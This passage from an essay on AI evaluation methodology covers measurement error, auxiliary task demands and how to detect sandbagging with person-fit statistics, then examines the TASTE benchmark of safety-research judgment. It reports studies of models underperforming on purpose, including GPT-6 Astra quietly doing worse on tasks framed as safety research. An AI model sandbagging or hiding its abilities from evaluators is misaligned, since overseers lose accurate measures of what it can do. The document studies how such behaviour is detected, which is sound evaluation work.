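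If two models in the same group differ by 1 on the capability measure, their true abilities differ by only 0.7 on average, because the rest of the measured difference is error. The evaluator will therefore find that target scores rise by 0.7 for each unit of measured capability. The two groups' averages differ by the full 1 on the capability measure, since random errors cancel out in an average. The evaluator predicts a gap of 0.7 on the target, observes a gap of 1 and reports a specific deficit of 0.3 that does not exist. In general:

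spurious deficit = (1 − reliability) × gap in general ability

Matching models on measured capability leads to the same error. Suppose average ability is 0 in the stronger group and −1 in the weaker group, and we compare models from both groups that measure −0.5. By chance, most of those from the stronger group scored below their true ability, which averages −0.35, while most of those from the weaker group scored above theirs, which averages −0.65. The matched models therefore still differ by an average of 0.3 in true ability.

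If one standard deviation is one unit of ability, a difference of 0.3 corresponds to about 7 percentage points on a test with a discrimination of 1 and scores near 50%. On WMDP, where stronger models get lower scores, the error would make the stronger group appear to have more dangerous knowledge than its capability predicts.

Testing more models makes a spurious deficit more likely to reach statistical significance. If the target test also has a reliability of 0.7, an evaluator with 20 models in each group would find a statistically significant deficit about 17% of the time. With 200 in each group, the figure would be about 90%. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) found the same pattern in simulations of psychological research. False positives were most frequent with large samples and moderate reliability, and their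 rate sometimes approached 100%.

### Reducing the error

The simplest remedy is to measure capability with more benchmarks. Reliability here must mean the share of variance in a benchmark's scores that reflects general ability, which can be much lower than the consistency of those scores. For example, a model could get nearly the same MMLU score every time, partly because it is particularly good at exam questions.

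In *Safetywashing*, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was about 0.68. If general ability is all they share, and they depend on it equally, 0.68 is also the reliability of a single benchmark as a measure of it. The average of k benchmarks then has a reliability of 0.68k / (1 + 0.68(k − 1)):

| Number of capability benchmarks | Reliability | Spurious deficit for a gap of 1 |
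| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

These figures apply to models that vary as widely as those in *Safetywashing*. Among models whose abilities are only half as spread out, 12 benchmarks would have a reliability of about 0.86, and 14% of any gap in ability would remain as a spurious deficit.

Evaluators can also correct the adjustment by dividing the slope by the reliability. In the worked example, dividing 0.7 by 0.7 gives the true slope of 1, and the spurious deficit disappears. But evaluators need to know the reliability. If they assumed 0.8, a deficit of about 0.13 would remain, and if they assumed 0.6, the weaker group would seem to have a special strength of about 0.17.

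A second capability measure can provide the correct slope without an assumed reliability. For example, suppose it is as reliable as the first and has independent errors. Models in the same group that differ by 1 on the second measure will differ by 0.7 on both the target and the first measure, so the correct slope is 0.7 / 0.7 = 1. Statisticians call such a second measure an instrumental variable. *Measurement Error-Robust Causal Inference via Constructed Instrumental Variables* (2024) notes that most corrections need either knowledge of the error, such as its variance, or extra data of this kind.

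*A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) describes other options. One is a latent variable model, which needs at least two measures of each ability. DeFreitas favoured structural equation models, which are of this type, and Westfall and Yarkoni recommend them because they keep false positives at the intended rate. Another option is simulation-extrapolation, in which researchers add more error to the capability measure, measure how much the apparent deficit grows, and extrapolate back to zero error. In the example, doubling the error variance would raise the apparent deficit from 0.30 to 0.46, and tripling it would raise the deficit to 0.56.

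Kearns criticizes methods based on principal components, like the one in *Safetywashing*, for ignoring measurement error. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size helps predict its capabilities, and its capabilities predict its benchmark scores with some error. This model predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the component-based method did.

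All these corrections assume that the errors are random. If a developer has trained its models on many public capability benchmarks, the models might score half a standard deviation too high on all of them. The evaluator would then predict safety scores that are too high and find a spurious safety deficit of about half a standard deviation, even if the capability measure were perfectly reliable. Capability tests that the developer had never seen would help, but more public benchmarks would not.

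## Other causes of a low score

Suppose model B falls short on the safety test by more than chance would explain, and by more than its general ability and the test's properties predict. It may still have the ability being tested. Something else in the test may lower its score, for example, or it may be deliberately underperforming.

### Auxiliary demands

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a child who can add may fail a written sum because they can't read the instructions. Hu and Frank (2024) took the idea from developmental psychology in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They point out that removing such a demand makes a test a purer measure of the ability, but not necessarily easier. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test harder without adding an auxiliary demand, while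 turning the sums into word problems adds one even if the arithmetic stays the same.

Suppose a model passes an item only if it understands the format and solves the problem. Two models each solve 80% of the problems they understand, but the stronger one understands the format 98% of the time and the weaker one only 60%. They score 78% and 48%. On a control test with a simple format, both might score 80%. The weaker model would seem to have a specific deficit of 30 points, although it solves the problems just as well.

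Hu and Frank found that auxiliary demands generally hurt smaller language models more than larger ones. They tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters on four skills, using a low-demand and a high-demand method for each. For grammar, the low-demand method was to check whether a model gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The high-demand method was to ask the model which sentence was more correct. They measured word prediction in a similar way. For two kinds of reasoning, they either compared the probabilities the model gave to several provided answers (low demand) or had the model write its own answer (high demand).

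Models generally did better with the low-demand method, and the difference between the methods shrank as models got larger. This interaction was significant for three of the four skills, but not for reflective reasoning, which was tested with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. The difference also shrank during the training of a single model with 7 billion parameters. In the Pythia family of models, it stayed about the same at every size.

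Guessing could explain part of the reasoning result. A model that cannot solve a problem will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it by luck. The weakest models would therefore show the largest difference in log-odds even if writing an answer imposed no auxiliary demand. The grammar result avoids this problem because both methods offer two options, but its interaction was only just significant (p = 0.046). The word prediction result (p = 0.005) is better evidence because that test directly compares the probabilities of the correct word.

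### Unfinished answers and missing steps

Newer models face other auxiliary demands, such as finishing an answer within a length limit. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), Qwen models gave a usable answer in 398 of 450 runs on MATH, but in all 450 runs on a second benchmark with the same limit. DeepSeek models gave a usable answer in 293 of 300 runs on MATH. Suppose a Qwen model would score 90% on both benchmarks with unlimited space. If it failed to finish a random 12% of its MATH answers, it would score 79% on MATH but still 90% on the other benchmark. An evaluator might then conclude that it had a specific deficit in maths. Evaluators can check for this by counting unfinished answers separately from wrong ones and repeating the test with a higher limit. Raising the limit removed most of the DeepSeek models' few failures.

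When a task has several steps, evaluators can also give the model the correct answers to the earlier steps and see whether it can do the last one. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 frontier models that handle text, images and video, using 10 tasks divided into 46 steps. On steps they classed as cognitive, the models averaged 41% unaided and 72% when given correct answers to the earlier steps, which removed just over half of the errors. On spatial and temporal steps, the same help removed just over a quarter of the errors. The low cognitive scores therefore came largely from errors earlier in the task, while the spatial and temporal weaknesses look more like real deficits.

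Supplying wrong answers to the earlier steps also raised cognitive scores in 10 of the 12 models, so some of the improvement probably came from seeing how to break the problem down rather than from the facts supplied. An evaluator who supplied only correct answers would have missed this and attributed too much of the failure to earlier mistakes.

The step on which a model does worst isn't always the one that makes it fail. In one task, accuracy was lowest on the fifth of six steps, yet supplying the answer to the second step alone raised the final score from 27% to 65%. The four best models differed in their unaided scores but scored similarly when given the correct earlier answers. Someone who compared only the unaided scores could have mistaken trouble with the earlier steps for a difference in the ability needed later.

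### Rating what each item requires

Rating what each item requires and checking which requirement is associated with failure is less work than testing every step. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, rates items on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, or how much material an item contains, and atypicality, or how unusual it is. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

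GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then plotted each model's success against the level of each demand and used the resulting curves to estimate the model's ability on each scale.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* illustrates the comparison with a model whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2. The model will probably fail an item whose demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. Its abilities exceed the demands on three of the scales, but the item requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2.

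The ratings help explain why one model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, got very different scores on four benchmarks that people have used to measure reasoning:

| Benchmark | Score | What the items mostly require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Simple reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Fairly hard reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Somewhat easier reasoning, but expert knowledge of science |
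| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Hard reasoning |

The model scored slightly lower on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy, although GPQA requires less reasoning. A low GPQA score may therefore reflect a lack of scientific knowledge.

A low score caused by volume, the amount of work an item requires, can also look like a reasoning deficit. A model that gets 95% of simple sums right will fully solve an item containing ten of them only 60% of the time. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Performance collapsed on large puzzles, which they took as evidence against real reasoning. But according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the larger puzzles mainly add volume, and the reasoning isn't much harder. A tower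 of 5 discs takes at least 31 moves, and one of 10 discs takes at least 1,023. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve the first 97% of the time and the second only 36%.

To find out which demand causes failure, evaluators can compare items that differ in one demand and match on another. Here are invented pass rates for a model that someone suspects of weak reasoning:

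| | Short items | Long items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy reasoning | 90% | 60% |
| Hard reasoning | 85% | 55% |

This model's score drops 30 points when length increases and only 5 when the reasoning gets harder, so length is the more likely cause of a low score. In real benchmarks, demands often increase together, so evaluators may have to write new items to fill in a table like this.

The ratings predict results better than a single difficulty rating does. Given one item that a model passed and one that it failed, predictions based on the 18 demands gave the passed item the higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the single rating. Because the ratings don't depend on other models' results, they can also reveal a deficit that every model shares, which comparison with a reference group of models cannot. But the scales cover only capabilities, so evaluators can't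 yet use them to rate how strongly an item pushes a model toward harmful behavior.

### Comparing only models that can do the task

Evaluators can also leave out models that seem unable to do the task at all. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published human data. It then repeated each comparison using only models that met a minimum standard on that task, such as doing better than chance on its simplest version.

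| Measure | All models, compared with people | Models that met the standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on the 2-back task | 26 points higher | 27 points higher |
| Letters recalled between sums | 18 points lower | 7 points higher |
| Accuracy on stories about false beliefs | 21 points lower | 15 points lower |

The memory deficit on the second task shrank to 7 points, which is within the margin of error. The deficit had come from models that could barely do the task. The excess of false alarms on the 2-back task did not shrink, so inability to do the task is a less likely explanation there.

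An apparent strength can also disappear when models that fail the basic task are excluded. People often falsely recognize words related to ones they have studied. Models seemed much less prone to this error, by 29 points relative to their false alarms for unrelated words. Among models that could tell studied words from new ones, the difference from people fell to 6 points and was no longer reliable. A model that can't recognize the studied words wouldn't be expected to mistake similar words for them.

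Meeting the standard doesn't prove that a model understands the task. Of the 32 models that met it on the 2-back task, 19 had a balanced accuracy below 60% (guessing would give 50%). Some may have been following a different rule from the one in the instructions.

The study also shows that the way a model has to answer can hide what it knows. Hou and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their answers to two-choice questions. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, people gave the correct one higher confidence about 71% of the time, counting ties as half, while models did so only 57% of the time. The researchers then looked at the probabilities the models assigned to the two options. In the 41 models with enough data, these probabilities favoured the correct answer in 76% of pairs, slightly more often than people's confidence did. The models therefore had a usable signal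 of whether they were right, but their reported confidence didn't reflect it well.

In another task, models classified strings of letters and placed a low or high bet on each answer. Gemma 3 27B classified 87% of the strings correctly but always bet low, which could reflect poor insight into its own accuracy or a preference for one of the letters used to label the bets. When the researchers varied which letter, A or B, stood for the high bet, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, so their bets mostly reflected a letter preference. Evaluators can easily check for this in any multiple-choice test by swapping the labels.

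### Inflated control scores

Sometimes the target score is normal and the control score is too high. Suppose B can solve 60% of reasoning problems it has never seen, but has memorized the answers to 30% of the problems in the control test. It will get those right and solve 60% of the rest, for a score of 30% + 0.6 × 70%, or 72%. If an evaluator expects similar scores on the two tests, B's normal score of 60% on the safety test will look like a 12-point deficit.

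Evaluators can check for memorization by writing new control items of the same kind. The new items may be harder than the old ones, so evaluators should compare B's drop in score with other models' drops. If B falls from 72% to 60% and similar models fall from 72% to 70%, memorization probably inflated B's score by about 10 points. Hu, Potetz and colleagues had people write all their questions from scratch to reduce memorization.

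A developer can also inflate the control score by training a model on many similar problems, without using any from the test. New items of the same kind won't reveal this, because the training helps with them too, but a control test in a different format might. Atypicality ratings can also help. If B does much better on familiar-looking items than on unusual ones with the same demands, and other models don't, B's score probably depends on familiarity.

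Whether practice on the control problems counts as inflation depends on what the control score is for. The model has become better at those problems, but its score is a poor guide to how well it should do on anything else, including the target test.

### Ability and willingness

In item response theory, "ability" includes a tendency to refuse harmful requests. But to explain a low score, we often need to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model that declines every chemistry question gets the same score as one that knows no chemistry.

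Whether a model can't do something or just doesn't do it matters more for some safety tests than others. HarmBench measures what models tend to do, so a low score is accurate even if the model could have refused. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge can be misleading, because the test measures what a model can do, and a model that withholds the knowledge might still give it to someone who asks in a different way.

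Open refusals are easy to spot if evaluators count them separately from wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 50% of the questions correctly, gets 10% wrong and refuses 40%. It was right on 83% of the questions it attempted, so its score of 50% is a poor measure of its knowledge. The 83% may be too high, because the model may have refused the questions it found hardest.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing differently on a test than one otherwise would, usually worse. It can be much harder to recognize than a refusal, because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. Test behaviour can show that a model has an ability, but Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that it can't show that a model lacks one unless the model cooperates.

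### Person-fit statistics

Psychometricians look for cheating and careless answers by checking for unusual patterns of passes and failures, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones. A person can have an unusual pattern even if their total score is normal.

In the earlier example of three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, a model that passes any two has an estimated ability of about 0.8. A model with that ability has a 33% chance of passing the two easier items and failing the hardest, but only a 4% chance of failing the easiest and passing the other two. The second pattern is therefore much more suspicious, even though both give the same score.

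A common person-fit statistic, l_z, extends this to a whole test. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answers the model gave, subtracts the total expected at the model's ability, and divides by the standard deviation of that total. A very negative value means the pattern of answers is improbable.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l_z could detect sandbagging on 196 HarmBench items. They told models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible, using three versions of the instruction. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, in others only to one category of harm or only to items with a trigger phrase. The researchers set the cutoff so that it would flag 10% of 171 models that had received no such instruction. The table gives the number of runs flagged:

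| Where the model was more cautious | Plain instruction | Persona | Incentive | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One category of harm | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

The statistic detected most selective sandbagging but missed most uniform sandbagging. A model that becomes more cautious everywhere mostly looks like an ordinary model with a stronger tendency to refuse. The exact rates are uncertain because there were few runs, and a result of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%.

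A check with a good detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms if sandbagging is rare. If 4 of 200 models sandbag selectively, the check will probably flag all 4, along with about 20 honest ones. Evaluators should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

### Comparing a model with its own past

Past results help detect uniform sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and compared the result with an earlier estimate. Uniform caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 units. On an item with a discrimination of 1 that a model would normally refuse half the time, a shift of that size raises the chance of refusal to 84%. Comparing the two estimates flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including all those with the plain and persona instructions that l_z had missed.

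Together, the two checks detected between 94% and 97% of runs of each kind. A run counts as detected if either check flags it, so the combination produces at least as many false alarms as l_z alone. The comparison also requires an earlier estimate made when the model was behaving normally, which evaluators may not have for a new model.

A model's results can also change because a provider has started running a different model under the same name. To check for this, researchers compared answers to individual items with answers they had collected earlier. Using 500 items per service, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Evaluators who compare new safety scores with old capability scores should make sure both came from the same model.

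### What the sandbagging result covers

The instructed models were too cautious, so they refused more and their HarmBench scores rose. The experiment therefore concerns changes in refusal and did not test whether person-fit statistics can detect a model that hides a skill, such as knowledge of dangerous chemistry. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that models acting on an instruction may be easier to detect than models that vary their answers strategically.

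Evaluators can't use a person-fit flag to tell sandbagging from a specific deficit either. A model that is poor at handling one category of harmful requests will fail easy items in that category while passing harder ones elsewhere, a pattern that is improbable if a single ability determines performance on all items. Repeating the flagged items without any sign that the model is being evaluated can help. If the model then does much better, it probably has the ability. If it does just as badly, a specific deficit becomes more likely, but evaluators still can't rule out that the model recognized the test.

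## Case study: do models judge safety research poorly?

AI companies hope that models will do much of the research needed to make AI safe, which would include deciding which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, the model has to pick the one that an experienced safety researcher preferred. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

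The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were at the frontier on general agentic benchmarks, which test multi-step work with tools, but scored only 51% and 48%, about the same as tossing a coin.

Comparing TASTE with the agentic benchmarks does not establish that models have a specific deficit in judging safety research. TASTE is the target test and the agentic benchmarks are the control, but nobody has matched them. The argument for a deficit has the same form as the one about model B in the opening table. People already say similar things about models in everyday use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom.

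### Building the pairs

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have motivated the proposals, and the researchers added some more. One of the final 45 questions was what research could help anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't include. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question.

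Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the 135 new proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They spent about 10 minutes per proposal in total.

Researchers working alone agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements they discussed, one of them had misread a proposal. In another 23%, they had different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalize. Discussion alone didn't raise the overall rate of agreement, but it seemed to help when a researcher was strongly confident afterwards.

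The benchmark therefore uses only pairs that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That researcher's preference is the label, the answer counted as correct. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs, but the 92 pairs involve only 50 proposals, and three researchers supplied 79 of the labels.

To estimate how well people do, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. The scores agreed with the labels 77.4% of the time on the 85 pairs where the scores were not tied. The team checked its choice of filters on these same judgments, so some of this agreement may be luck, and a new group of researchers would probably agree with the labels somewhat less often.

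### What noisy labels do to the scores

If researchers often disagree with the labels, some of the labels are probably wrong, and even a perfect judge would lose points. Suppose there is a correct answer for every pair, every researcher finds it with the same probability q, and their errors are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For an agreement of 77%, q must be about 0.87. A judge who finds the correct answer with probability t then matches the label with probability 0.87t + 0.13(1 − t):

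| Judge | Correct answers | Expected score on TASTE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 87% |
| Typical researcher | 87% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64% | 60% |
| Coin | 50% | 50% |

This is only an illustration, because its assumptions are doubtful. The labels are probably more accurate than the comparison scores, because the labels come from strongly confident researchers and the scores from researchers with any level of confidence. If 95% of the labels were right, the other researchers would be right about 80% of the time and Fable 5 about 61%.

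The researchers' errors may not be independent either. All ten came through two organizations. If they were all too enthusiastic about some technique, they would agree with one another but be wrong, and a model that judged the technique correctly would lose points.

Noisy labels shrink the gap between two judges. In the table, Fable 5 trails a typical researcher by 23 points in correct answers but by only 17 in score. The noise therefore can't have created Fable 5's shortfall, though it makes the test worse at telling judges apart.

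Results on the least disputed pairs also suggest that bad labels are not the main problem for the models. On the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' judgments supported the label, Fable 5 scored 64%. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came second overall with 59%, scored 57%.

### Nineteen scores close to chance

With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is 5.2 points, so the margin of error is about 10 points. If 19 models guessed at random, the highest score would be about 60% on average and the lowest about 40%. The actual scores ranged from 41% to 60%.

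The 19 scores have a variance of about 26 (a standard deviation of 5.1 points). Chance alone would give a variance of about 27 if the models' errors were independent, so the estimated true-score variance and the test's estimated reliability are both zero. But models that tend to make the same choices should differ less by chance, so there may be small real differences between them.

A test like this can't rank the models, however much they differ in general ability. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, five points more than Opus 5, which came out nine months later. Opus 5 would presumably be far ahead on an agentic benchmark. An evaluator who compared the gaps on the two tests would conclude that Opus 5 had a large specific deficit in judging research, relative to Haiku 4.5, but the same gaps would appear if Opus 5 had no deficit and TASTE just failed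 to separate the two models.

Small changes to the test also shift the scores by more than the gap between these models. The main results come from asking models to predict what the researchers would prefer. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgment instead, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%, while Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, so describing Opus 5 as "near chance" depends partly on how the question was worded. Haiku 4.5 scored 40% on the main version with the pairs containing the four most common proposals removed.

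Comparing models with each other can't reveal a deficit they all share, so we also need the human results, which give better evidence of a real weakness. Fable 5 trails the researchers by 17 points. The standard error would be about 7 if the pairs were independent, but they are not fully independent because many share a proposal. On the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals, the researchers' estimated score falls to about 70% and Fable 5 gets 62%, a gap of 8 points with a standard error of about 9.

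### Pairs from the same question

Most of Fable 5's shortfall comes from a small part of the test. In 74 pairs, the two proposals answer different questions, and in the other 18 they answer the same one. Baig and colleagues ran every pair both with the questions shown to the model and with them hidden:

| | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question (18 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 76% | 82% |
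| Fable 5, questions shown | 69% | 31% |
| Fable 5, questions hidden | 61% | 47% |

With the questions shown, Fable 5 scores about 62% overall and trails the researchers by about 16 points. The 18 same-question pairs account for about 10 of those points, although they are only a fifth of the test.

On those pairs, models seem to prefer the proposal that answers the question more directly. The instructions are to judge the quality of the ideas, not how well they answer the question. But 42% of the models' explanations for same-question pairs relied mainly on the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by 17 points on average, from 29% to 47%.

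Ignoring a visible question looks like an auxiliary demand, since a model could judge research well and still fail to ignore the question. But hiding the question only brought the models up to about chance, so they probably have other difficulties too. It is hard to conclude more from 18 pairs.

Fable 5's 69% on the other pairs also needs caution, because it is the highest of 38 scores from 19 models, each tested with the questions shown and hidden. With the questions hidden, Fable 5 scored 61%. Still, random guessing would rarely produce a score as high as 69% in 38 tries, and Kimi K3 did nearly as well both ways, with 66% and 65%. Some models therefore probably have a modest ability to judge proposals from different questions. The researchers lead Fable 5 by only 7 points on these pairs, about one standard error.

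### Knowing and weighing

The models may also detect relevant features of the proposals but give them too little weight. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more practical to carry out and which was more novel. The models' ratings of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their ratings of novelty correlated with the labels (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own preferences.

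By a rough calculation, a judge that always picked the proposal these models rated as more novel would match about two thirds of the labels, more than any of the models did in the main test. Novelty was the best of three features Baig and colleagues tried, so its result will look better than it should. But if the result holds up, part of the models' problem is that they weigh the proposals' qualities differently from the researchers. The researchers also weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently from one another in 21% of their disagreements.

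Fable 5 scored 46% when it saw only the proposals and 60% when it also saw the rubric the researchers had used, so instructions about what to value can matter a lot.

### A pool of similar proposals

The proposals may make the test unusually hard for models. Opus 4.6 wrote all of them, and 72% of the researchers' scores were 2 or 3. The proposals are too similar for most judges to separate reliably.

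Opus 4.6 also graded the proposals and filtered some out before the researchers saw any. If it removed the ones with flaws that a language model can recognize, the remaining differences in quality are mostly ones that language models tend to miss. A model that was good at rejecting poor proposals in general could then score near chance on TASTE, because another model had already rejected them. People would be less affected, since they can notice different flaws. The published scores are not enough to determine how large this effect is.

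### Research judgment outside safety

If models judge research in other fields just as badly, the deficit is not specific to safety. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests a related skill on eight tasks from AI research and development. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to decide what to try next. The coding agent is the same for every model, so differences in coding ability don't affect the comparison.

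The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that reaches an expert's result with half the compute scores 2. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best human attempt at each task, so models can already be very good at choosing experiments when they see the results.

TasteVal separates models well and TASTE does not, but this doesn't show that models are good at research judgment in general and bad at it in safety. TasteVal allows a model up to 120 hours of experiments, whereas in TASTE the model makes one decision from a written description. Opus 5.5 is also newer than all 19 models tested on TASTE.

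Sherburn also shows how a trend can depend on the scale. The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that, while their performance measured by final scores kept doubling about every 15 months. Comparing TasteVal's trend with TASTE's would therefore give very different answers depending on the measure chosen.

Models do worse on other research work that lacks a quick test of success. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on average than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were about equal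 on the index, so general capability does not explain that gap.

Anthropic found a similar problem in biology when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with teams of experts. According to the company's system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the importance of technical details. For example, it overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. The quoted passages don't compare its calibration with people's, so they can't show how large the weakness is.

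Models have done well at some kinds of safety research. Anthropic built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 that each tried to fix one known failure, such as deception, in a small model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked its scores on safety benchmarks and tried again. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, though Opus 4.8 scored only 55% on TASTE.

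These results fit a simple pattern:

| | Quick, checkable result | No quick, checkable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research | Anthropic's agents beat researchers' ideas | Best model scores 60% on TASTE, researchers 77% |
| Other research | Best model beats the best expert attempts on TasteVal | No model meets Epoch AI's employee standard |

The models do well in the left column and poorly in the right, whether or not the subject is safety. If that difference is real, the models are weak at judging work that is hard to check. But these are four unmatched tests of different models, each with a different human standard, so the table only suggests this explanation.

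### Reasons to expect a real deficit

There are good reasons to think that hard-to-check research is especially hard for models. Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks where a program scores every attempt. This is expensive when an expert has to read each answer, and harder still when nobody will know the right answer for years. Baig and colleagues give the examples of forecasting the risks from future AI systems and detecting deception, which requires working out what a model believes and intends.

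frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, makes a similar distinction. Tasks that produce a number suit models because anyone can check the result, but people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. Some questions are hard to turn into such tasks at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. AI companies have automated more and more of the measurable tasks in capabilities research, so we might expect models' judgment there to improve faster.

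But this argument predicts the same weakness wherever results are slow or ambiguous, not just in safety research. It also applies to people, since safety researchers get little feedback on their judgments too, and they agreed only 53% of the time when they worked alone. The argument can explain why models trail people only if people learn to judge research without quick feedback, perhaps by watching colleagues' projects succeed or fail over several years.

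A model could also do worse on safety research because it treats the subject differently. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra coding tasks that differed only in whether they were described as safety research or capabilities research. The model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety description and 16% under the capabilities description, according to results quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026). Telling it to be careful widened the gap by 50%.

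Because the tasks were matched, unequal discriminating power probably doesn't explain the result. The result is much better evidence of a safety-specific effect than anything in TASTE, but the effect may have little to do with ability. Marcus Williams, whose comments appear in the same article, thinks the simplest explanation is that the model treats the tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. The effect did not appear in GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't explain that model's 48% on TASTE.

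### A control test for TASTE

The missing control is a second set of proposal pairs that comes from another field but otherwise matches the first. The field should be close enough to safety research for the same people to judge both sets. If safety researchers judged the safety proposals and biologists judged the biology proposals, a difference between the two human scores might just mean that one group was better at judging. Ordinary machine-learning research would work, because many people know both fields. The questions in the second set should be as hard to check as TASTE's, such as which training methods will still matter in five years.

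The same model should write both sets of proposals from the same kind of human examples. Evaluators should use the same scoring guide, discussion time and confidence rules, and aim for the same rate of agreement. They should also stop filtering the proposals with a language model, or at least check how much the filtering changes the scores.

Some pairs in each set should be easy enough that a model with no deficit would score far above chance. Otherwise, a model could score 50% on both sets and trail people by the same amount on each, which would hide any deficit specific to safety. Widening the range of quality would help, for example by having weaker models write some of the proposals.

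Evaluators would then select pairs until the two sets had the same discriminating power in a reference group of human researchers, and check the match on other researchers. TASTE's ten researchers are too few for this. Even if the two sets matched in a group of 50 people, with scores correlated at 0.5, the score variances in the wider population could plausibly differ by a factor of about 1.6.

The sets would also have to be larger. With 92 pairs in each, the difference between the two human-model gaps would have a standard error of about 10 points. Evaluators would need around 660 independent pairs in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time, so labelling both larger sets at the same rate would take about 1,300 hours, plus the reference group's time.

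A third set could test the explanation based on feedback. It would use proposals for experiments that people have already run but not published, with the actual results deciding which proposal was better. Evaluators would match it to the other two as closely as they could. Here are three possible outcomes, in points by which people lead a model:

| Safety proposals | Machine-learning proposals | Proposals with known results | Likely explanation |
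| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 17 | 17 | The model is weak at judging proposals of any kind |
| 17 | 17 | 0 | The model is weak when results are hard to check |
| 17 | 0 | 0 | The model has a specific deficit in judging safety research |

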